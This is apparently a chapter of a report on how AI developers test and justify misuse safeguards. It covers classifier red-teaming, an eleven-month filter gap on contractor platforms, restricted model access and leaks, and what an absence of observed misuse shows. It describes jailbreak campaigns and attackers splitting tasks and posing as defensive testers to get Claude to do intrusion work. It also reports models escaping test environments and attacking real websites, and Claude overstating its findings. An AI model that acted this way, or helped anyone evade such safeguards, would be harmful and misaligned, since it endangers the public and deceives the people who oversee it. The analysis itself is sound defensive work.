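The uplift model needs one set of tests on the unsafeguarded model, to estimate what attackers would gain from it, and another on the safeguarded one, to measure how long evasion takes. In March 2025, two months before the example safety case appeared, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that companies should report both. They distinguish four combinations of results:

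| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe behind the company's own service, if the weights are secure | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

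If a company reports only one set of results, readers cannot tell two of the boxes apart. Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent correctly. But on 39 questions that were more openly dangerous, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 only 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

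Few companies at the time reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1, but Anthropic published results for a "low-refusal" version of its models, and Google for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Meta wrote that it had not detected meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, but did not make clear which version it had tested.

One objection is that a single convincing argument is enough, so a developer doesn't need to test a model's refusals if the model is harmless without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal results show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next model, and that capability results show how bad a jailbreak or theft would be. They attribute the objection to the logic of safety cases, under which a developer can stop testing once it has made its case. Feakins and two co-authors call this reading questionable, because engineers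 who use safety cases keep evaluating a system until they retire it.

Bowen and colleagues want companies to report a third kind of result, on how easily attackers can get around the safeguards. For a dangerous model, this matters more than the refusal rate, because the model might refuse every dangerous question asked plainly and still answer them under a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find. Only an evasion-cost curve would reveal that weakness.

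### Later templates

Work since then has focused on making such reports comparable. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether they tested the underlying model, the model as configured for use, the safeguards, or people working with the model. A developer that reports a low score without saying which of these it tested could pass off a good filter as a lack of capability, or the reverse.

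Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer reusable templates, including one for arguments about marginal risk, in which a developer who has no absolute measure of safety compares the new system with whatever people already use. The weakness, Lee and colleagues point out, is that many of those existing systems were never formally certified. A release that adds little risk to a dangerous baseline may satisfy the comparison even though the total risk is high. They also observe that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the model may change without notice, and the safety case then no longer describes the system in use.

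Feakins and co-authors object more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI begin too late. A developer trains a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe to release, whereas in other safety-critical industries the case covers design decisions from the start. They warn of "paper safety", in which a company uses the document only to approve a decision it has already made. The example safety case is open to this criticism because it starts with a finished and dangerous assistant. An appendix does discuss removing dangerous material from the training data, but notes that this may not work well because much of that knowledge also has legitimate uses.

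GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is the proposal closest to a successor. It calls for shared benchmarks of safeguard performance, including how often safeguards block harmless requests, and for requirements that become stricter as a model's uplift increases. It also recommends that companies judge whether safeguards are adequate for each major way they offer a model, rather than once per model. This would change the calculation in the uplift model, because an attacker can choose the platform with the weakest safeguards, and an average over all platforms would hide that weakness. GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would rate a deployment against different kinds of attacker. Most current evaluations couldn't support such a rating, because they focus on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the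 system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

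## How well safeguards have held in tests and in service

A developer arguing that its safeguards are sufficient needs to know how hard they are to defeat and whether they are running. The most detailed public evidence on both comes from the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Red-teamers attacked early versions of the main filter for thousands of hours and seldom made much progress. Anthropic later discovered that the filter had not been running on one large stream of traffic for eleven months.

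### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company did not quantify this standard because no solid real-world statistics exist on AI-assisted weapons. Instead, it committed to identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and to putting significant obstacles in the way. It expected such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on making universal jailbreaks hard to find.

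The first layer is Constitutional Classifiers, language models that read users' requests and the main model's answers in real time and block harmful ones. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, permissible but close to prohibited, and clearly harmless, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of all three. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were not meant to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact.

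More powerful classifiers search past traffic offline for jailbreaks that the first layer missed. They cannot interrupt a conversation, but Anthropic can use their findings to decide what to fix. The company also pays bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, for example by having a language model write many variations on the attack and training a classifier to block them. More basic flaws may take weeks or months to fix.

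Some customers have legitimate work that the classifiers would block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic can exempt such customers from some blocking after manually checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor exempted customers.

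### Red-teaming the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 red-teamers to attack an early version of the system. According to Anthropic's summary, the red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on it in total. None found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

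In a public challenge on another early version, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and some succeeded. An automatic grader checked each answer against a list of details that a good answer should contain. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

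Participants' methods did not carry over easily from one question to the next. Even those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active effort for the last one. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker gets no such feedback, so in this respect the challenge was easier than a real attack.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but its rubric scores are weak support for this. Successful jailbreaks' average scores on the eight questions total 38.7 points, compared with about 56 for a model without safeguards. But on six of the questions, the jailbreak average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Anthropic suggests that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so the gap may mostly reflect the choice of pass mark. On the second question, the jailbreaks scored higher than the unguarded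 model, 4.8 to 4.4. Anthropic also cites an internal uplift study of one jailbreak, and that kind of study is a better test of whether jailbreaks make answers worse.

Anthropic also put different classifiers into service from the ones in the challenge. The production versions are smaller and are designed to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might be less robust as a result. Some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so a result for eight chemistry questions may not hold for biology. Before launch, Anthropic tested the newer classifiers with its own staff, outside partners and a bounty programme. These tests revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had effective remedies for all of them.

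### What hours of failed attack establish

Three thousand hours of work without a universal jailbreak does not rule out that attackers would find one with more time. If every hour had the same chance of producing one, the rule of three would put that chance below about 1 in 1,000. Attackers who put in 10,000 hours between them could then expect to find up to about ten.

But total hours don't show how long each person kept trying. If all 405 people in the first test took part, they spent about seven and a half hours each on average, whereas the fastest of the four winners in the later challenge needed 33. A test in which hundreds of people give up after a day provides little evidence about whether safeguards would stop someone who persists for a week. A red-team report would be more informative if it gave the distribution of hours per person as well as the total.

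The average of 50 hours covers only the people who succeeded. The other 335 stopped before getting all eight questions answered, so a typical participant would have needed longer, if they could have done it at all. This is reassuring about an attacker who works alone and has to find a jailbreak from scratch.

It is much less reassuring about attackers as a group, because one person's success can spread to others. About 1.2 per cent of those who passed the first question went on to answer all eight. Among 250 people with the same mix of skill and persistence, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-4/339)^{250}$, or about 95 per cent. If that person publishes the method, nobody else has to spend 50 hours finding it. Other users would start far ahead, though they might still need some skill to adapt the method to their own questions, as the winners' slow progress suggests.

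The safety argument therefore relies on fixing jailbreaks as much as on resisting them. Anthropic often needs one to ten days for a fix, but that period starts only when it learns of the jailbreak. It can find a published jailbreak by watching the forums, but may detect a private one only if the offline classifiers flag it. Anthropic also concedes that its protection is weaker against threats in which the attacker needs only a little guidance. It left these out of its main analysis because it considered them less likely, though it was not confident about that.

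The bounty is meant to encourage people to report jailbreaks instead of selling or sharing them. Anthropic calculates that its top payment of $26,000 comes to $520 per hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. But the novice attacker in Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' example safety case has almost $30,000 to spend, and a seller could find several buyers for the same jailbreak. The bounty probably works best on people who wouldn't sell to an attacker anyway but might otherwise post a jailbreak online or not look for one.

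### Eleven months without the filters

AI developers pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic hires many of these people through outside vendors. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous biological content had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

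The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Vendors vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the less sophisticated of the two kinds of attacker in its policy. According to a footnote, such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) and a security blog's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), give matching dates and numbers of people and exchanges.

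The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the human users had typed during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

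| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not reported by The Next Web |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | a random 30 |
| Everyone else | 62 | all 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, substantial help with a bioweapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

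The review is good evidence about ordinary contractors but much weaker evidence about red-teamers, the job that Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got. Suppose Sonnet 5 flags 90 per cent of harmful conversations, an invented figure. Staff would then have had a 90 per cent chance of reading a single harmful conversation held by an ordinary contractor, so finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. They would have read a red-teamer's conversation only if it was flagged and also among the 30 they chose from 378. The chance of that is about 7 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.93.

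A longer campaign would have been easier to catch. If 20 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts had come from one attacker, the random sample would have included at least one of them about four times in five. The reader would still have had to distinguish it from the transcripts of genuine red-teamers, whose job is to ask for the same dangerous information.

The shortness of the conversations is also weak evidence, because each contractor had about 2,700 exchanges on average, enough to ask dozens of related questions in separate short conversations. Anthropic similarly argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because the steps of a bioweapon project may each look harmless and reveal their purpose only when viewed together. A review that judges transcripts one at a time could miss that pattern.

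### How the risk estimate changed

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and rated the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the risk in February was low rather than very low. Clubic gives the revised rating as "low but not negligible".

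The change in the rating is small, and the reason for it matters more. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is right, because a company that has overlooked one route to its models for eleven months should have less confidence that its list of routes is complete, even if a review finds that nobody misused the one it missed.

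In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models beyond their assigned work. According to The Next Web, the models included Claude Mythos Preview, which the contractors could use for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

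Anthropic was also slow to notice failures in its cyber tests. According to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first of these incidents occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. thezvi writes that 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access and that three of them involved attacks on real websites, and asks whether Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved in other ways.

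Part of the explanation may be that some of its monitors read very little traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists sampling rates for internal traffic from 100 per cent of some agents' reasoning to 0.02 per cent of miscellaneous requests. It places the cyber incidents in a category sampled at 0.2 per cent. At that rate, if the monitor picks requests independently, it has only an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one request in a series of 100 harmful ones.

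### Whether the safeguard was on

Red-teaming measures how often the classifiers hold when they are running, but not how much traffic they cover, because red-teamers attack a system on which someone has made sure the classifiers are on. The contractor incident is evidence about coverage. Another 3,000 hours of failed attacks would not have revealed the flag on the contractor platforms.

A coverage gap can undo a safeguards argument even if the classifiers are very strong. In the invented example with 100 attackers a year, the added risk exceeds the threshold if the safeguards deter 70 of them instead of 80. The same would happen if ten attackers found a route with no classifiers, and making the classifiers harder to jailbreak would not stop them.

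The incident also shows why a developer should be careful about counting several safeguards as independent layers. If blocking fails on 1 per cent of dangerous conversations and the log independently misses 1 per cent, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But if one setting controls both, a single mistake disables both, as happened on the contractor platforms. The loss of the log was probably one reason the mistake lasted so long, because a reviewer who sees no flags cannot tell whether nobody is asking dangerous questions or the logging is off.

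In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic judged that its safeguards made it unlikely an attacker would exploit the exemptions for trusted users. It said it granted these exemptions after manual vetting. However, about 50,000 contractors were also in effect exempt, without Anthropic's knowledge or vetting. The judgement may have been reasonable for the customers Anthropic had in mind, but it did not account for these contractors.

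It is easier to test whether safeguards cover every route to a model than whether they withstand attack. A developer could list every route, regularly send a known harmful request through each one, and check that the classifiers block it and the log records it. This needs no skilled attackers, and a failure is unambiguous. But the test would miss any route left off the list, and Anthropic had left the contractor platforms out of its risk assessment altogether. Someone outside the safeguards team could compile the list from billing or network records, which would show traffic that the team had forgotten.

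A safety case should therefore report both how well the safeguards resist attack and what share of traffic they were running on. The share would need updating throughout deployment, because changing one setting can quickly make the reported figure wrong.

### Disclosures by other developers

Anthropic said it published the failure partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. When The Next Web covered the report in August 2026, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, but those cases concern containing models, not filtering misuse by people. In September, Google reported that someone had tried to use its Gemini model to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026).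 Google was reporting attempted misuse, not a safeguard it had found switched off.

The lack of similar disclosures is weak evidence that other companies have no such gaps. A company might disclose nothing because it has no gap, because it has not looked for one, or because it found one and kept it private. For most of those eleven months, Anthropic would have looked no different from a company with complete coverage.

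Outsiders have also done little to check Anthropic's account of the incident. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. To test the conclusion about the contractor traffic, an auditor could start with the 348 flagged red-teaming transcripts that were not in the random sample.

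## Restricting who may use a model

A developer can also withhold a dangerous capability from the public and offer it only to people it has vetted. The safety argument then changes from "the model cannot do it" or "the safeguards will stop it" to "the people who can reach the capability will not misuse it". That is a claim about people, so capability tests and jailbreak tests cannot establish it alone. It holds only if all of these are true:

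- Vetting keeps out people who intend harm, including those who work for respectable organisations.
- Approved users do not share their accounts, and nobody steals them.
- Nobody steals the weights.
- The argument covers the developer's own staff and contractors.
- Everyone else is really shut out. If the public can buy a filtered version of the same model, the filters have to hold.

### Mythos Preview and its uninvited users

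In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, were supposed to have it. The programme began with roughly 50 organisations, including launch partners Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more in June and required each to meet its security requirements before getting access. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

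Organisations like these have much more to lose than to gain from cyber-attacks, so few are likely to misuse the model deliberately. But this is only weak evidence that an individual employee or supplier with a login won't misuse it.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on the chat service Discord reached the model on the first day by guessing its web address. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group based its guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. It used the model continuously, though not for cyber-attacks.

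This is very probably the April incident in which contractors had access to the model for about two weeks before an outsider tipped Anthropic off. Withdrawing access quickly is of limited use if it takes that long to learn that someone should not have it. The intruders took no weights, but that is weak evidence that the weights were secure, because people who can already use a model have little reason to steal it.

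The risk of a leak also grows with the number of organisations in the programme. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39 per cent, and with 200 it is about 87 per cent. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such capabilities. At that scale, a developer has to assume that leaks will happen and rely on detecting them.

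### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic began selling one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cyber filters but without the biology and chemistry filters. This design is sensible because the cyber filters would still apply to anyone who stole a biologist's account.

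Restricting Mythos 5 keeps its capabilities from the public only while Fable 5's filters work. Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The institute's progress matters more than the bounty programme's result, because once one capable team succeeds, others can copy its method.

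A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". In the launch announcement, it said months of work had made its safeguards robust enough. It did not mention any decisive results from the week in between, though there may have been some.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable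 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing that weaker models could not provide. In its tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, those particular answers added almost no risk. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

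The suspension shows that a developer can switch off a model on its own servers for everyone at once, which is impossible after publishing the weights. But vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and some US organisations got it back only after the government approved them on 26 June. The shutdown also could not take back any flaws or exploits that users had already found and saved.

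The government forced this withdrawal over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, so the episode doesn't show whether a developer would take a profitable model offline on its own judgement. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release.

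### Identity checks and hardware keys

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran programmes that let security workers apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities on 1 September, it said a limited group would get the model first but declined to give specifics, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). Under Daybreak, the public gets Astra with standard safeguards, and organisations in the Red tier get a version that refuses less. Users in the Blue tier get that version only if they work inside a Red-approved organisation. Even Red members need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

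OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as Astra and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, multi-factor sign-in |
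| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing, plus a declaration that the applicant does background checks and controls its devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, identity verification and a physical security key |
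| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6 | Life-science organisations and government bodies | A legitimate mission, a credible use, governance and control of access |

Some of these checks are technical and hard to get around by deceiving someone. OpenAI gave individual Daybreak members until 1 October to register a physical security key. A thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still doesn't have the key, although the member can lend it to someone else. Anthropic's software enforces the seat limits in its developer console, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the extra access in every workspace.

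Other checks depend on the applicant's honesty. Firms only have to attest that they carry out background checks and control their staff's devices, so a careless or dishonest firm could get through. In an October version of its guide, Anthropic said it might turn down organisations that could be compelled to hand over access, or that mainly served military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It also moved existing Glasswing members into the most powerful tier without reapproving them for current models.

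Monitoring is supposed to catch the people whom vetting misses. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, but customers who already have an exemption remain exempt. Anthropic therefore cannot review those customers' past conversations for a pattern of misuse, although its live filters can still block requests.

OpenAI's published figures for GPT-Rosalind-6 show how much depends on vetting customers. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2 per cent of questions and got 63.3 per cent right, while Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent and got 78.3 per cent right. For about a fifth of the questions, OpenAI therefore relies on its judgement of customers instead of a refusal. It also tells customers to have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment, which guards against the model's mistakes but not against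 a customer who means harm.

Neither company says in the guide to its cyber programme how many dishonest applicants the checks would catch. The companies could test the checks much as they test jailbreak resistance, by paying people to apply with invented firms or borrowed credentials and counting how many are approved. They could also pay approved users to try passing their access to someone else. Without such tests, outsiders can see that the vetting is elaborate but cannot tell how well it works.

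### Staff and contractors

A customer list does not cover people who use a model inside the company. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that companies had not deployed safeguards on models they run internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. There was a similar gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where traffic went unfiltered for eleven months.

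The evidence against this part of the argument is stronger than the evidence against customer vetting, which has few public tests. A developer relying on restricted access should therefore treat its own employees and suppliers as users, with the same identity checks, limits and logs as customers. Some will need an unfiltered model for safety research, but they do not all need it all the time.

### How long a head start lasts

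In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Open-weight models will eventually catch up too. At that point, restricting one company's model to vetted users will do little to keep the capability from attackers.

Anthropic's own public models caught up sooner. In the benchmark results for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scores 67.6 per cent on a test of cyber operations, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. It also does better at rediscovering known software flaws and designing proteins. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the public with safeguards on, so restricting Mythos 5.1 now keeps that level of capability out of reach only if the safeguards on Opus 5.5 also work.

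Restriction also gives AI companies power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the cybersecurity industry. A small hospital outside the programme may face the same attackers as a bank inside it but have weaker tools. In April, OpenAI opened more powerful cyber tools to verified users while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to pass as legitimate users.

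*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another way of spreading the benefit, which Anthropic tried in August. Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches through a product called Claude Security. The resulting list of flaws and fixes gives them much of what defenders need without free use of the unfiltered model. The remaining danger is that someone submits a target's code, which is easy when the code is public.

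The best argument for restriction is that it gives defenders a head start, and there is some evidence for this. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* makes a similar case for giving biodefenders an advantage. But a head start of a few months probably helps less in biodefence, because vaccines and drugs usually take much longer to develop than software patches.

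Even in software, finding flaws is only the first step, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. The 10,000 figure therefore overstates the protection gained so far, because attackers with a comparable model could still exploit any unpatched flaw.

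## What observed misuse, or its absence, shows

Once a model is in use, its developer can also cite its record as evidence of safety, such as millions of people using it for months with no reports of a serious attack that relied on it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such attacks would happen if the model were dangerous, and on how likely anyone would be to notice one.

### What a quiet year rules out

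Suppose harmful events occur independently at an average rate of $r$ per year, and someone detects each one with probability $d$. Over $T$ years, the expected number of detected events is $rdT$. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, for which the chance of zero is

$$P(\text{none detected}) = e^{-rdT}$$

With the same 5 per cent cutoff as for failed capability tests, and since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, the highest rate that the silence leaves open is

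$$r \approx \frac{3}{dT}$$

This is the rule of three with $dT$ in place of the number of trials. After a year in which the developer observes no misuse despite perfect detection, the true rate could still be three events per year. If the developer detects only 10 per cent of events, the true rate could be 30 per year.

The absence of observed misuse is even weaker evidence when the events are rare. A reviewer might start at even odds on whether a model causes a catastrophe once in ten years on average or once in a hundred. Even with perfect detection, a year without a catastrophe gives a likelihood ratio of $e^{-0.1}/e^{-0.01}$, or about 0.91, for the higher rate against the lower. This reduces the odds of the higher rate by only 9 per cent, and its probability from 50 to about 48 per cent. Halving the odds would take almost eight such years, and developers replace their models within months.

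The bound also assumes that every event is equally easy to detect. Suppose a monitor catches half of clumsy attacks and 1 per cent of skilled ones. A year with no detections would then give an upper bound of about six clumsy attacks per year and 300 skilled ones.

### Strong and weak silence

METR based its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 partly on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. If the model could have done so, many laboratories would have tried, and some would have published the results. The absence of reports is weaker evidence about covert work on a weapon, which would be rarer and deliberately hidden.

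The table puts invented numbers on the difference. It assumes that a harmless model would produce no events at all.

| Invented case | Events per year if the model is dangerous | Chance of detecting each | Likelihood ratio of three silent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories automate a scientific field | 40 | 50% | 0.007 |
| Groups secretly develop a weapon | 2 | 5% | 0.98 |
| Attackers cause a catastrophe | 0.1 | 100% | 0.98 |

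The absence of observed misuse is almost worthless as evidence in the last two cases, for different reasons. Better monitoring would make it more informative about secret weapons work, where perfect detection would lower the ratio to 0.61, but not about catastrophes, which everyone would already notice.

The absence of reports that METR cites is strong evidence only for the claim METR used it to support. A company that used Opus 4.6 to speed up its own research by half, for example, might have good commercial reasons to tell nobody.

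### How developers find misuse

Developers run classifiers on their traffic, investigate suspicious accounts and look for details that connect them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's investigators look for patterns of behaviour because a single request to translate a text or modify some code could be innocent.

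Google also gets evidence from Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates break-ins for the affected organisations. Google can therefore learn of attacks that used another company's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's findings with evidence from Google's own Gemini models. In one break-in that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026, the attacker used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

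A developer can estimate $d$ from two separate sources, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some and then fishing again. Suppose account monitoring finds 40 operations, incident responders find 20, and 10 are on both lists. Monitoring found half of the responders' cases, so it probably catches about half of all operations, which suggests a total of about 80. The true total is likely higher, because attackers who are good at avoiding one kind of detection are probably good at avoiding the other.

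### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

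The group's software split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also slowed the group down by reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

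Anthropic eventually detected the attack because of its length, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began to develop systems to detect such attacks earlier. If those changes worked, detecting no attacks in a month before September 2025 is weaker evidence that there were none than detecting no attacks in a month afterwards.

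Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, but thought that attackers were probably using other companies' frontier models in similar ways.

### The September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers without permission. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic reported no misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos-class models.

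The absence of detected misuse gives only limited reassurance. Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of the period, because it launched in June and then went offline for 18 days. Even with perfect detection, nine weeks without a case would be consistent with a rate of up to about 17 cases per year. With 10 per cent detection, the figure would be about 170. Mythos models were available only to vetted organisations, so their users included fewer potential attackers.

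Readers also cannot infer how common misuse was from the number of cases, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. In one, Russian-speaking operators whose methods matched state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations. Whenever a security product detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic concluded that lone operators could now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

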